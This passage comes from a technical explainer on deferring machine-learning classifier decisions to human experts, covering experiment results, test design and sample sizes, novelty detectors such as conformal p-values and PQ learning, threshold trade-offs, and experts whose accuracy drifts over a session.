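e_shown = b_N · P(expert right | model right) + (1 − b_N) · P(expert right | model wrong)

Suppose a radiologist who can see the classifier's answer reads 95% of scans correctly when the classifier is right and 40% when it is wrong. The radiologist will then be right on 92% of familiar scans, where the classifier is 95% accurate, and on 70% of unfamiliar scans, where it is 55% accurate. If the same radiologist working alone would be right on 85% of familiar scans and 75% of unfamiliar ones, seeing the classifier's answer improves accuracy on familiar scans but reduces it on unfamiliar ones. A trial that used only familiar scans would not detect the reduction.

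Experiments disagree about whether people notice that a model has become less reliable. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, found that people relied on a model more on unfamiliar cases, where it was worse, a result that Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call surprising in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*. In the experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan, people judging pretrial release agreed with the classifier less often on unfamiliar defendants and were less likely to accept its wrong predictions. When people guessed professions from biographies, they agreed with the classifier slightly more often on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers suggest that people turned to the classifier when a text was too short to judge confidently.

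Another 1,080 participants per task in these experiments received some form of help, such as the classifier's predictions, highlighted features or an interactive tool for changing the inputs. People with help did not significantly outperform the classifier alone on unfamiliar cases in any task. Live predictions raised people's accuracy in the task about professions, but made no significant difference in the two tasks about defendants. They also made people more likely to accept wrong predictions. People judging defendants found help more useful when it included the interactive tool, but the tool did not make them more accurate.

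*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A classifier that is confidently wrong on an unfamiliar case could therefore make the expert less careful when care is most needed. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), a commentary by researchers who study safety-critical work, reports that bad predictions tend to make experts perform worse.

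The mix of cases affects how well people correct a model. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants could adjust an AI's predictions. They should have made larger adjustments when the inputs were unlike the training data, but participants who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases adjusted both by amounts that were too similar. They ended up 143% to 176% further from the best prediction than participants who saw only one kind. A warning on unusual cases reduced this distance by an average of 35%, an endorsement of the model on ordinary cases by 28%, and both together by 49%. An expert who receives only unfamiliar cases may therefore use the classifier's answers better than one who receives a mixture, which is one reason to test experts on the mix they will see in deployment.

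Lai and colleagues asked people to decide in advance where to trust a model. The researchers trained the model to find abusive comments on Wikipedia and tested it both there and on Reddit, where it was much less accurate. Online workers searched for comments containing a chosen word, looked at the model's predictions and decided whether to trust it on comments with that word. Others worked without the model and wrote rules that reported every comment containing a given word. The experiment had 240 participants, with 30 in each group on each site.

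On both sites, the workers' choices raised the model's precision, the share of reported comments that were abusive. The combination also beat the simple word rules on Wikipedia, but not on Reddit. On Reddit, workers who had seen a list of the words the model relied on most produced less precise sets of rules than workers who had no model. The list included a common swear word, which many workers adopted even though Reddit users often write it in harmless comments. People could identify where the weakened model was more trustworthy, but on Reddit, the unfamiliar site, they would have done at least as well without it.

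### When the expert has information the model lacks

Most of these experiments gave people and models the same inputs, so they don't measure advantages such as a radiologist's knowledge of the patient's history or a judge's chance to question a defendant. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test of general-purpose AI models and radiologists on difficult images, notes that a correct diagnosis often depends on clinical context. Participants in pilot interviews by Liu, Lai and Tan thought that a biography contained enough information to identify a profession, but that the defendants' records left out crucial facts. An expert who could obtain those facts might do much better than the 56% that people scored on unfamiliar defendants.

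The extra information must also be available for the unfamiliar cases. Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of scans from a new group of patients, and a radiologist is right on 80% with the patient's history and 68% without it. If a share h of these patients have a history on file, the radiologist's advantage is

80h + 68(1 − h) − 70 = 12h − 2 percentage points

When there is no consultation cost, deferral helps only if more than one patient in six has a history. A hospital that takes in patients from abroad might fall below that share.

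Testing the radiologist with and without the history shows whether the advantage depends on it. If the advantage disappears without the history, the hospital could try giving the history to the classifier, which may cost less than a radiologist's time on every such scan. If the radiologist is better from the image alone, giving the classifier the history may not be enough for it to match the radiologist.

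### Running the measurement

How a tester chooses cases can decide the result. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) gives an example from Ullman and colleagues, who cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last step lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points but the models' by only 14, which seemed to show that people use features the models ignore. When other researchers used a model to choose the crops, the model's accuracy dropped more sharply than people's.

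Case selection matters in the same way for deferral. If a tester collects cases that the classifier got wrong, any expert will look better than the classifier. Collecting the expert's known mistakes has the opposite effect. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* deliberately uses the kind of cases that separate novices from experts, and compares models with readers ranging from first-year residents to senior radiologists. That is a sensible way to see which level of human experience a model matches, but the choice of cases may favour senior readers. They may not have the same advantage on a random sample of scans from a hospital's new scanner.

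A fair test goes as follows.

1. Define the unfamiliar group by its inputs or source, such as a new scanner or patients under 16, before looking at anyone's answers.
2. Draw cases from the group at random, including those the deferral rule would keep.
3. Have the experts answer without seeing the classifier's answer or knowing whether the system deferred the case. Give them the time, tools and patient information they have at work.
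4. If the real system will show its answer, have a comparable group of experts read the same cases with the answer visible.
5. Score the expert and the classifier against a label that neither helped to produce.
6. For every expert and subgroup, count the cases that both got right, only the expert got right, only the classifier got right, and both got wrong.

People tend to fail on the same images, so a panel that labels a scan may repeat the expert's mistake. The expert's answer is then counted as correct, and a classifier that gave the right answer is marked wrong. Labels based on a biopsy or the patient's later course avoid this problem, although such results may exist only for patients whose doctors already suspected disease.

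Blind reading of a mixed list measures experts' skill, but it doesn't show how seeing only deferred cases affects their accuracy. To test this after launch, a team can add a few random cases to some experts' lists, leave only deferrals on the others, and compare the two groups' accuracy on the same deferred cases. Experts tire and change over time, so the result applies only to the people tested and the conditions of the test.

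### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the true accuracy is 80% for the expert and 70% for the classifier. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with at most a 5% risk of announcing a difference when none exists. If the expert and the classifier answer separate random samples, each sample needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 290 cases

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. The design needs about 580 labelled cases in total.

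It is better to have both answer the same cases. Cases that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is more accurate, so the necessary number depends on the share d of cases that exactly one of them gets right. For a difference in accuracy of δ, it is about

n = (1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − δ²))² / δ²

| Cases that exactly one gets right | Error consistency, κ | Cases needed for 80% against 70% |
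|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0 | 296 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 233 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 155 |

When the expert's and the model's errors overlap only by chance, the number of cases needed is about the same as for one of the separate samples, but a single set of cases serves both. More overlap reduces the number further. Small differences take many more cases to detect. If exactly one of the two is right on 30% of cases, detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 940 cases.

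Suppose a hospital tests 250 unfamiliar scans. The radiologist and the classifier are both right on 150, only the radiologist is right on 50, only the classifier on 25, and neither on 25. The radiologist's accuracy advantage is (50 − 25) / 250 = 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. Deferral looks worthwhile if the hospital needs a gain of less than 3 points to justify a consultation, and remains uncertain if it needs 5.

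The radiologist could be better on average but worse on some subgroup. Suppose 50 of the scans are of children, and the radiologist alone is right on 5 of these and the classifier alone on 11. The radiologist is then 15.5 points better on adults and 12 points worse on children. But with only 50 scans, the interval for children runs from about −27 to +3, so the team needs more children's scans before it sets a separate rule for them. A test meant to determine which is better in each subgroup needs the full number of cases in each.

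Extra readings of the same cases don't replace new cases. If five radiologists each read 60 scans and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the 300 readings estimate average accuracy about as precisely as 100 independent ones. Similarly, in each task of Liu, Lai and Tan's study, the 216 unaided participants made 2,160 judgements of unfamiliar cases, but those cases came from a pool of only 180.

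A hospital that makes 50,000 scans a year, of which 1% are unfamiliar, will need more than five months to collect 233 unfamiliar scans. Until then it must rely on weaker evidence, such as the first few dozen blind readings and what the experts know that the classifier doesn't. If a missed disease is much worse than an unnecessary reading, the hospital can reasonably send every unfamiliar scan to a radiologist in the meantime, provided the radiologist reads it blind and the hospital records both the radiologist's answer and the classifier's.

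## Adding a check for novel inputs

A hospital has to recognise unfamiliar scans before it can send them to a radiologist. A novelty detector scores how much each scan differs from the training data and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The classifier's confidence can't replace this score because it doesn't measure novelty.

### Why low confidence is not novelty

A classifier is uncertain when two or more of the labels it was trained on seem about equally likely. This can happen with familiar inputs, and a classifier can also be confident about a novel input, meaning one that differs from anything in the training data.

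| | Classifier confident | Classifier unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | A clear scan from the usual scanner | A scan from the usual scanner with a faint shadow that might be pneumonia |
| Novel input | A disease absent from training, which the classifier confidently calls "no pneumonia" | A scan that a new scanner has blurred until either label seems possible |

A confidence rule defers both cases on the right and keeps both on the left, so it misses the novel case where the classifier is confident. Li, Lu and colleagues explain why such cases arise in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has some features typical of dogs, the classifier can confidently call it a dog.

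Such mistakes are common. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models trained on ImageNet, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images. Thresholds on confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of the novel images on average. A language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on its own dataset, but the same kind of threshold accepted over 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of those datasets tests the same task, so many of the accepted examples may have been harmless.

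A novelty check can also mistake familiar cases for novel ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects, and the models' predictions about which one to name are often uncertain. Uncertainty scores separated these familiar photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where chance is 0.5.

### Scores for novelty

One alternative measures distance in feature space. Just before its output, a neural network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. Write z for the features of a new image, μ_k for the average features of training images with label k, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, scaled by that variation:

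distance(x) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

This check fails if the network never learned the features that distinguish novel images from familiar ones. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the distance score separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537. The score also includes many features that don't help identify the novel images. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but directions chosen for one kind of novel image made the score worse at finding other kinds.

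A density score estimates how common inputs like x were in training and flags the rare ones. Even a perfect density estimate can be a poor detector. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers scattered around 0 and novel ones are scattered around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct density model gives −2 and 2 the same score, although novel inputs almost never fall near −2. This score ranks a random novel number as more unusual than a random familiar one 86% of the time. Ranking the numbers by size instead would put the novel one higher 92% of the time, but choosing that rule requires knowing where novel inputs will appear.

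The energy score is related to density but uses the classifier's raw label scores f_k(x), before the softmax turns them into shares:

energy(x) = −log Σ exp(f_k(x))

Energy is high when every raw score is low. It still depends on the features the classifier learned for its own labels, and it was one of the scores that accepted most novel images in the ImageNet test.

Disagreement within an ensemble has a different weakness. It reflects uncertainty about which classifier is right given the training data, so it tends to shrink as those data grow, even though novel inputs can still arrive. Li and colleagues showed this with a Bayesian version of a network's last layer, which got worse at detecting novel images as they added familiar ones to its training data.

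### Conformal prediction

None of these scores has an obvious threshold. Conformal prediction supplies one with a guarantee attached. It was developed to put error bounds on predictions, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the version that splits the data in two:

1. Use one part of the data to train a classifier and choose a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label.
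2. Calculate the score of the correct label for every case in the other part, the calibration set.
3. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, take the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, list every label whose score is no higher than that.

If the 90th score is 0.70, the list contains every label with a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 gets one label, and a scan with 0.55 and 0.45 gets both.

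The list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time, however poor the classifier is. This is because the new case's score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks when it is sorted together with the 99 calibration scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but scans from before and after a change of scanner are not.

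A novelty detector uses the same ranking argument without labels. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, define the p-value of a new case as

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration cases at least as unusual as x) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. If 12 of 999 calibration scans are at least as unusual as the new one, its p-value is 0.013. Flagging every case with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of no more than 5% on average. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), as the distribution in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) implies, so a hospital with 50 calibration scans could never flag anything at a threshold of 0.01.

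*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) assumes exchangeability only among the calibration cases and the familiar new ones, so the novel cases can come from any distribution. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms but does not ensure that novel cases are detected. Random scores would also satisfy it, flagging 5% of familiar cases and 5% of novel ones.

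A change in the mix of familiar cases can break even the false-alarm guarantee. Suppose children make up 2% of the calibration scans, and the detector flags half of the children's scans and about 4% of the adults', or about 5% overall. If children later make up 30% of the scans, the detector will flag about 18% of all scans, even though every kind of scan was in the training data.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn. With 99 calibration cases and a 5% threshold, a detector's false-alarm rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. With 999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values whose guarantee holds with high probability for the hospital's own calibration set, but the adjustment can make novel cases harder to detect.

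Novel cases hidden in the calibration set have a similar effect. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that they usually make the detector flag too few inputs. For example, 50 of 999 calibration scans might be novel without anyone noticing, and more unusual than all the rest. A new scan that ranks in the middle of those 50 would then get a p-value of about 0.026, and a threshold of 0.01 would miss it.

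### A detector with a tuned boundary

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Ruijiang Gao and colleagues put a detector for novel inputs before the router. Their system chooses actions, such as what price to offer a customer, and learns from records that show only the result of the action a person took.

1. Train the algorithm and the router together on past decisions and their rewards.
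2. Fit a detector to the training inputs. One option is a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of them.
3. When a new case falls outside the boundary, send it to a person.
4. When it falls inside, let the router choose between the person and the algorithm as usual.
5. After launch, collect a small set of cases with known rewards, and move the boundary to wherever the whole system would have earned most on them, after subtracting the cost of people's time.

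The last step is there because the algorithm may still do better than the person on cases that differ only slightly from the training data. The boundary can move far enough out to flag no cases, or far enough in to flag them all.

In the simulation mentioned earlier, which shifted the average of one feature, the total rewards were as follows.

| Size of shift | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Router without detector | Router with detector |
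|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,821 | 5,090 | 5,322 | 5,253 |
| 3 | 1,821 | 3,489 | 3,741 | 3,774 |
| 5 | 1,821 | 2,988 | 3,090 | 3,185 |
| 7 | 1,821 | 2,561 | 2,651 | 2,950 |
| 9 | 1,821 | 2,555 | 2,654 | 2,978 |

The detector lowered the reward by about 1% at the mildest shift and raised it by 11–12% at the two largest. Even those gains are only about 1.3 times their standard error if the runs were independent. The algorithm still earned more than the person at the largest shift, so sending every shifted case to the person would have been a mistake.

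The researchers also trained on one set of digit images and tested on another, with simulated people whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%. With training on house numbers and testing on handwritten digits, the detector made almost no difference. When the two sets were swapped, the reported totals imply that the algorithm got fewer than 9% of about 70,000 test images right, no better than guessing among ten digits. At the lowest penalty for using people's time, the router without a detector scored 19,912. The tuned detector sent every image to the people, who scored 43,066.

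The last test used real answers from five crowd workers, who had labelled sentences from biomedical journals. Gao and colleagues split the sentences so that the training and test sets differed, and kept 150 cases for tuning the boundary. With 30% of the data used for training, the workers alone scored 425 and the router 327. The detector again sent everything to the workers, so it also scored 425.

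In the hardest tests, the detector effectively turned the algorithm off rather than picking out individual novel cases. That is useful, but the tuned system also had 150 labelled cases from after the shift, which the plain router lacked. A fairer comparison would let the router use the same cases to retune its own cut-off.

### Conformal outliers in fraud detection

*Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* (Pearson, 2024; thesis, Instituto Superior Técnico, Lisbon) combines a conformal detector with learned deferral to several fraud analysts.

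1. A neural network turns each bank account application into features. A density estimator then learns how common those features are among honest applications and, separately, among fraudulent ones.
2. A calibration set gives each label a density threshold that a chosen share of its cases exceed.
3. The system lists every label whose threshold a new application exceeds. An empty list means that the application resembles neither kind.
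4. Applications with an empty list go to the analyst with the best average record who still has time.
5. For all the others, a one-vs-all deferral rule compares the estimated accuracy of the classifier and of each analyst on that application.

An optimiser assigns a whole batch of applications at once. It also adjusts the detector's threshold so that the analysts can spend their limited time on novel applications first.

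Pearson tested the system on a synthetic dataset of a million applications modelled on real ones. About 1% were fraudulent. A separate alert model had flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, and 12% of these were fraudulent. Pearson trained the system on three months of alerts, calibrated it on the next month's and tested it on those from the month after. To create novel cases, Pearson added noise to the numerical fields, categorical fields or both in 20% of the test applications.

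The table gives the average cost per 100 applications, where a missed fraud costs 1 and a false accusation costs 0.056. Five simulated analysts handled 40% of the applications.

| Noise | Conformal check, then learned deferral | Density-adjusted learned deferral | Learned deferral alone | Conformal check alone | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5.06 | 4.93 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
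| Categories only | 4.81 | 4.80 | 5.07 | 5.23 | 5.31 |
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Adding the conformal check to learned deferral cut the cost by 18% under high noise but made no real difference when the noise affected only numbers. Pearson also compared learned deferral alone with the conformal check alone across 500 combinations of settings. Learned deferral did better about 94% of the time under the milder kinds of noise when analysts took at least 40% of cases, while the conformal check did better about 78% of the time under medium and high noise.

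The density-adjusted system pulls the classifier's probabilities towards even odds where training data were sparse, and pulls each analyst's estimated accuracy towards that analyst's past average. It has no hard cut-off, and even odds still give the classifier an estimated accuracy of one half, so the optimiser could assign the classifier some very unusual applications. This probably explains why the hard cut-off did better under high noise.

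The way the analysts are simulated biases the results toward deferral. The simulation starts from the true label and makes an analyst wrong with a certain probability, so an analyst can recognise fraud in an application even when noise has scrambled its details. A real analyst would see only the scrambled details. Strong artificial noise is also easy to detect, and the analysts had time to review twice as many cases as there were noisy ones. The results show that the design works if experts stay reliable on novel cases, and a team has to measure that reliability separately.

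### What PQ learning guarantees

Neither design guarantees that its detector will catch the cases the classifier gets wrong. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) introduced PQ learning, which limits the errors that go undetected. P is the distribution of training inputs, and Q is the distribution of inputs after launch, which can be anything.

A system that must always answer cannot have such a guarantee. Suppose every patient in the training data had a temperature below 38°C and was healthy. A rule that labels 40°C dangerous and a rule that labels it safe both fit these data perfectly. Whichever answer the classifier gives at 40°C is wrong under one of the two rules, and every patient after launch might have that temperature. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) notes that the training distribution P and the deployment distribution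 Q may not even overlap.

A system that can abstain can decline to answer at 40°C. It could also avoid every error by declining everything, so PQ learning limits abstentions on familiar cases as well. With high probability, the system must satisfy

(share of Q that it answers wrongly) + (share of P that it declines) ≤ ε

The learner also needs a batch of unlabelled cases collected after launch, because any classifier makes some mistakes, even close to its training data, and the new cases may cluster around one of them. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each scan might look normal by itself, but a dense group of similar scans is suspicious.

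Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows.

1. Fit a classifier h that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among the other classifiers in the same family that agree with h on all the training data, find the one that disagrees with h on the most new cases.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat with the remaining cases until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new batch.

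The proof assumes that the true labelling rule belongs to the family. The true rule agrees with h on the training data, so it is always one of the candidates in step 2. When the algorithm stops, the true rule therefore disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the batch, and those disagreements are h's errors. Each round declines more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never declines a training case, so it seldom declines fresh cases of the same kind.

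The guarantee is weak without a lot of data. For a family with a VC dimension of 10, with 100,000 cases from before launch and 100,000 from after, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the system will decline at most 9.9% of familiar cases and wrongly answer at most 19.9% of new ones. These are worst-case figures, and real performance may be much better. Halving these limits takes about four times as many cases, compared with about twice as many when there is no shift. The researchers prove that for some families no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

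The system can abstain far more often on new cases. Its abstention rate on them can be as high as its rate on familiar cases plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the smallest share of cases that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. In the three-region example, this distance is 30%, the share of cases from the new region C. A system that declines up to 5% of familiar cases might therefore decline up to 35% of cases after launch, and experts would have to answer all the declined cases.

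Label noise makes the trade-off worse. If the best classifier in the family is wrong on a share η of cases both before and after launch, no learner can always keep both its error rate and its abstention rate on familiar cases below √(η/8), which is 5% when η = 2%. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives an error bound in which one term is divided by the permitted abstention rate. If the relevant classifiers have a training error of 1%, this term is 20 percentage points when the system may decline 10% of familiar cases, and 10 points when it may decline 20%.

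Step 2 can also be computationally intractable because it requires a search through the whole family of classifiers. For arbitrary training distributions, PQ learning of even a simple "all of these conditions hold" rule is as hard as learning rules made of several such lists, where satisfying any one list is enough. Whether those rules can be learned efficiently was still an open problem as of May 2026. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that rules made of s lists become much easier to learn when the training inputs are uniformly random strings of bits. The exponent in their running time grows with the square of the logarithm of s, while the exponent in the best earlier running time grew roughly with the square root of s.

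A practical approximation is to train a second classifier to tell training inputs from new ones, and decline the inputs it clearly classifies as new. Goldwasser and colleagues tried this with handwritten letters, training on lowercase and testing on a mixture of lowercase and capitals. The method kept errors low and declined mostly capitals. A method built without the new inputs also did well, making errors on 0.8% of cases, but it declined 21% of the familiar letters.

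*Learning When to Stop* extends the idea to tasks with many steps, such as driving. The system compares its policy with a few others that fit the training data equally well, and stops as soon as one of them would act differently. Like Rejectron, the basic method assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, so it doesn't protect against concept shift.

### Choosing the threshold

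A team using a real detector has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Suppose 200 of 10,000 cases are novel, and the detector flags 80% of the novel cases and 5% of the familiar ones. It sends 160 novel and 490 familiar cases to experts, so only about a quarter of the 650 reviews concern novel cases.

Suppose the classifier would otherwise have answered all 650. If experts are 25 percentage points more accurate than the classifier on the novel cases and 5 points less accurate on the falsely flagged ones, the change in correct answers is

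160 × 0.25 − 490 × 0.05 = 40 − 24.5 = 15.5

The detector therefore gains one correct answer for every 42 reviews. Small changes to the assumptions can turn this into a loss.

| Change to the example | Reviews | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | +15.5 |
| 100 novel cases | 575 | −4.8 |
| 500 novel cases | 875 | +76.3 |
| Experts only 10 points better on novel cases | 650 | −8.5 |
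| Experts as good as the classifier on false alarms | 650 | +40.0 |
| Experts 10 points worse on false alarms | 650 | −9.0 |
| Stricter threshold: catches 60%, flags 1% of familiar cases | 218 | +25.1 |
| Looser threshold: catches 95%, flags 20% of familiar cases | 2,150 | −50.5 |

With the other figures unchanged, the detector breaks even when about 123 in 10,000 cases are novel, or when experts are about 15 points better on the novel cases.

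The stricter threshold catches fewer novel cases but gains more correct answers with a third of the reviews. To see why, let g be the experts' advantage on novel cases, l their disadvantage on false alarms and c the cost of a review, measured in correct answers. Sending a group of flagged cases to experts is worthwhile if the novel share of the group exceeds

(l + c) / (g + l)

If reviews carry no penalty, the break-even share is 5/30, or about 17%, so the team should loosen the threshold only while at least 17% of the newly flagged cases are novel. Moving from the stricter threshold to the original one adds 40 novel and 392 familiar cases, so only 9% are novel. If each review carries a penalty of 0.03 correct answers, the break-even share rises to 27%, and the original 650 reviews are no longer worthwhile even as a whole. Expert time may separately limit the number of reviews.

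A conformal threshold of 5% limits the proportion of familiar cases the detector flags, but it does not control the share of false alarms among all flagged cases, which also depends on how many cases are novel. Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values also work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the threshold to the batch to keep the expected share of false alarms below a chosen level.

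The calculation should include only cases that the existing deferral rule would have kept. If the rule already defers 100 of the 160 novel cases and 150 of the 490 familiar ones, the detector adds deferrals for only 60 novel and 340 familiar cases. With the same differences in accuracy, adding the detector would result in a net loss of two correct answers.

### When detectors fail

Subtle shifts are hard to detect because the novel inputs share most of their features with familiar ones. Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of a very large vision model that had learned from internet-scale data. The classifier was trained on both familiar and novel images, and a real detector would not have the novel ones. Even so, its AUROC stayed below 95% on the hardest set of novel images. Combining distance and confidence scores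 improved detection for some models and datasets but not for others.

Some novelty is harmless. If a classifier reads slightly noisy scans as well as clean ones, flagging them wastes the radiologist's time. Good classifiers ignore changes that don't affect the label, so the better a classifier copes with such a change, the harder the change is to detect from its outputs. Making a classifier more sensitive to novelty can also make it less accurate. Outlier exposure, for example, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images. In tests by Li and colleagues, it improved the detection of most new kinds of object but lowered accuracy on altered pictures of familiar objects by more than 10%.

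A team can also tune its detector on the wrong kind of outlier. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with a third label for "anything else" trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. Similarly, a hospital that sets its threshold using blurred scans may miss a new disease in sharp scans.

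Before relying on a detector, a team can collect several kinds of unusual case, such as scans from another manufacturer's machines, children's scans and rare diseases. It can hold out each kind in turn, as in the tests of deferral rules, and set the detector's threshold using the others. For each held-out kind, the team needs to measure how many cases the detector catches and how accurate the classifier is on those it misses. Missing most children's scans does little harm if the classifier is as accurate on them as the radiologist.

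## Handling experts whose reliability or identity changes

A novelty detector examines cases, so it does not detect a change in the expert if the cases stay the same. Mou and colleagues extend the optimal rule by letting the expert's reliability depend on the time t. When consultation is free, the system should defer if e_t(x) ≥ a(x).

Tracking changes in an expert's accuracy helps only when that accuracy crosses the classifier's. Suppose a classifier is right on 88% of a certain kind of scan, while a radiologist is right on 95% in the morning and 80% in the afternoon, and equal numbers arrive in each half of the day. Over the whole day the radiologist averages 87.5%, so a rule fitted to that average would never defer, and the system would be right 88% of the time. Deferring only in the morning would raise accuracy to 91.5%. The same calculation applies if a weaker colleague takes over at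 noon, or if a trainee improves from 80% to 95%. But if the radiologist's accuracy fell only to 90% in the afternoon, the system should defer all day, and knowing the time would not improve its decisions.

Large changes in expert reliability do occur. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity was 82.7% early in the morning and 71.7% late in the morning. They also examined 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 CIFAR-10 pictures. Strong drift was rare on that easy task, and only 18 workers lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of the session.

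### Tracking an expert who drifts

Mou and colleagues built two deferral rules that account for time. One has a separate "defer" output for each step of a session. The other uses a recurrent network, which processes cases in order and carries forward a summary of earlier ones. At each step, this network receives the current image's features and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. It gets this feedback after every case in training, but in use only for deferred cases that someone has verified, so it keeps the last known result until a new one is available.

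The main test used three of the 18 workers with large declines. Each worker's record was turned into an accuracy curve with 50 steps, and a simulated expert followed the curve. At a given step, the expert had the same chance of being right on every picture. The table gives system accuracy.

| Worker's pattern | Ordinary rule | Separate output per step | Recurrent rule | Recurrent rule without feedback |
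|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.3% |
| Temporary lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% | 93.6% |
| Gradual decline, partial recovery | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% | 94.8% |

Withholding all feedback reduced performance by at most 0.36 points. The recurrent rule had learned in training when each worker's accuracy would fall, so it could estimate the worker's current accuracy from the step number alone.

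The researchers also replayed the workers' real answers, which depend on the picture as well as the time. The recurrent rule beat the ordinary one by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last gain could be due to chance. This shows that the gains persist when some pictures are harder than others. But the accuracy curves came from these same 200 answers per worker, so the replay doesn't show that a worker would follow the same curve on another day. One worker lapsed halfway through a session, and there is no obvious reason to expect a lapse at the same point in the next.

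Changes that follow a daily rhythm are more likely to recur. Mou and colleagues tested this case on chest X-rays by simulating a radiologist whose reliability varied over the day. They took the pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by radiology residents, whose preliminary reports needed more correction as the day went on, with some recovery around midday. They trained a separate model for each weekday, and the system's average AUROC for detecting 14 findings rose from 0.792 to 0.836. With a rhythm taken from emergency work, it rose from 0.774 to 0.806.

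Those gains depend on an exaggerated drift. The researchers first scaled the rhythm to the range of accuracy measured for real radiologists, 69.5% to 88.5%, but this variation was too small to change the deferral decisions. They then amplified it until accuracy swung between about 50% and 100%, which they describe as a stress test. A hospital whose radiologists vary only as much as in the first version may do just as well with an ordinary deferral rule.

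The same approach works for an expert who improves. On tweets that might contain hate speech, a simulated moderator's accuracy rose from 65% to 94% over ten steps, and the recurrent rule raised system accuracy from 93.0% to 93.9%.

### Drift that nobody foresaw

Since most of the gain came from a pattern learned in training, the recurrent rule offers less protection when a radiologist has slept badly or is falling ill. Mou and colleagues tested this by lowering the simulated expert's accuracy for five steps without retraining the rule. The table shows the recurrent rule's lead over the ordinary one during the drop, in percentage points.

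| Worker's pattern | No drop | 5-point drop | 15-point drop | Part due to feedback, 15-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp decline late in the session | 3.33 | 3.02 | 2.43 | 0.58 |
| Temporary lapse, then recovery | 2.15 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Gradual decline, partial recovery | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

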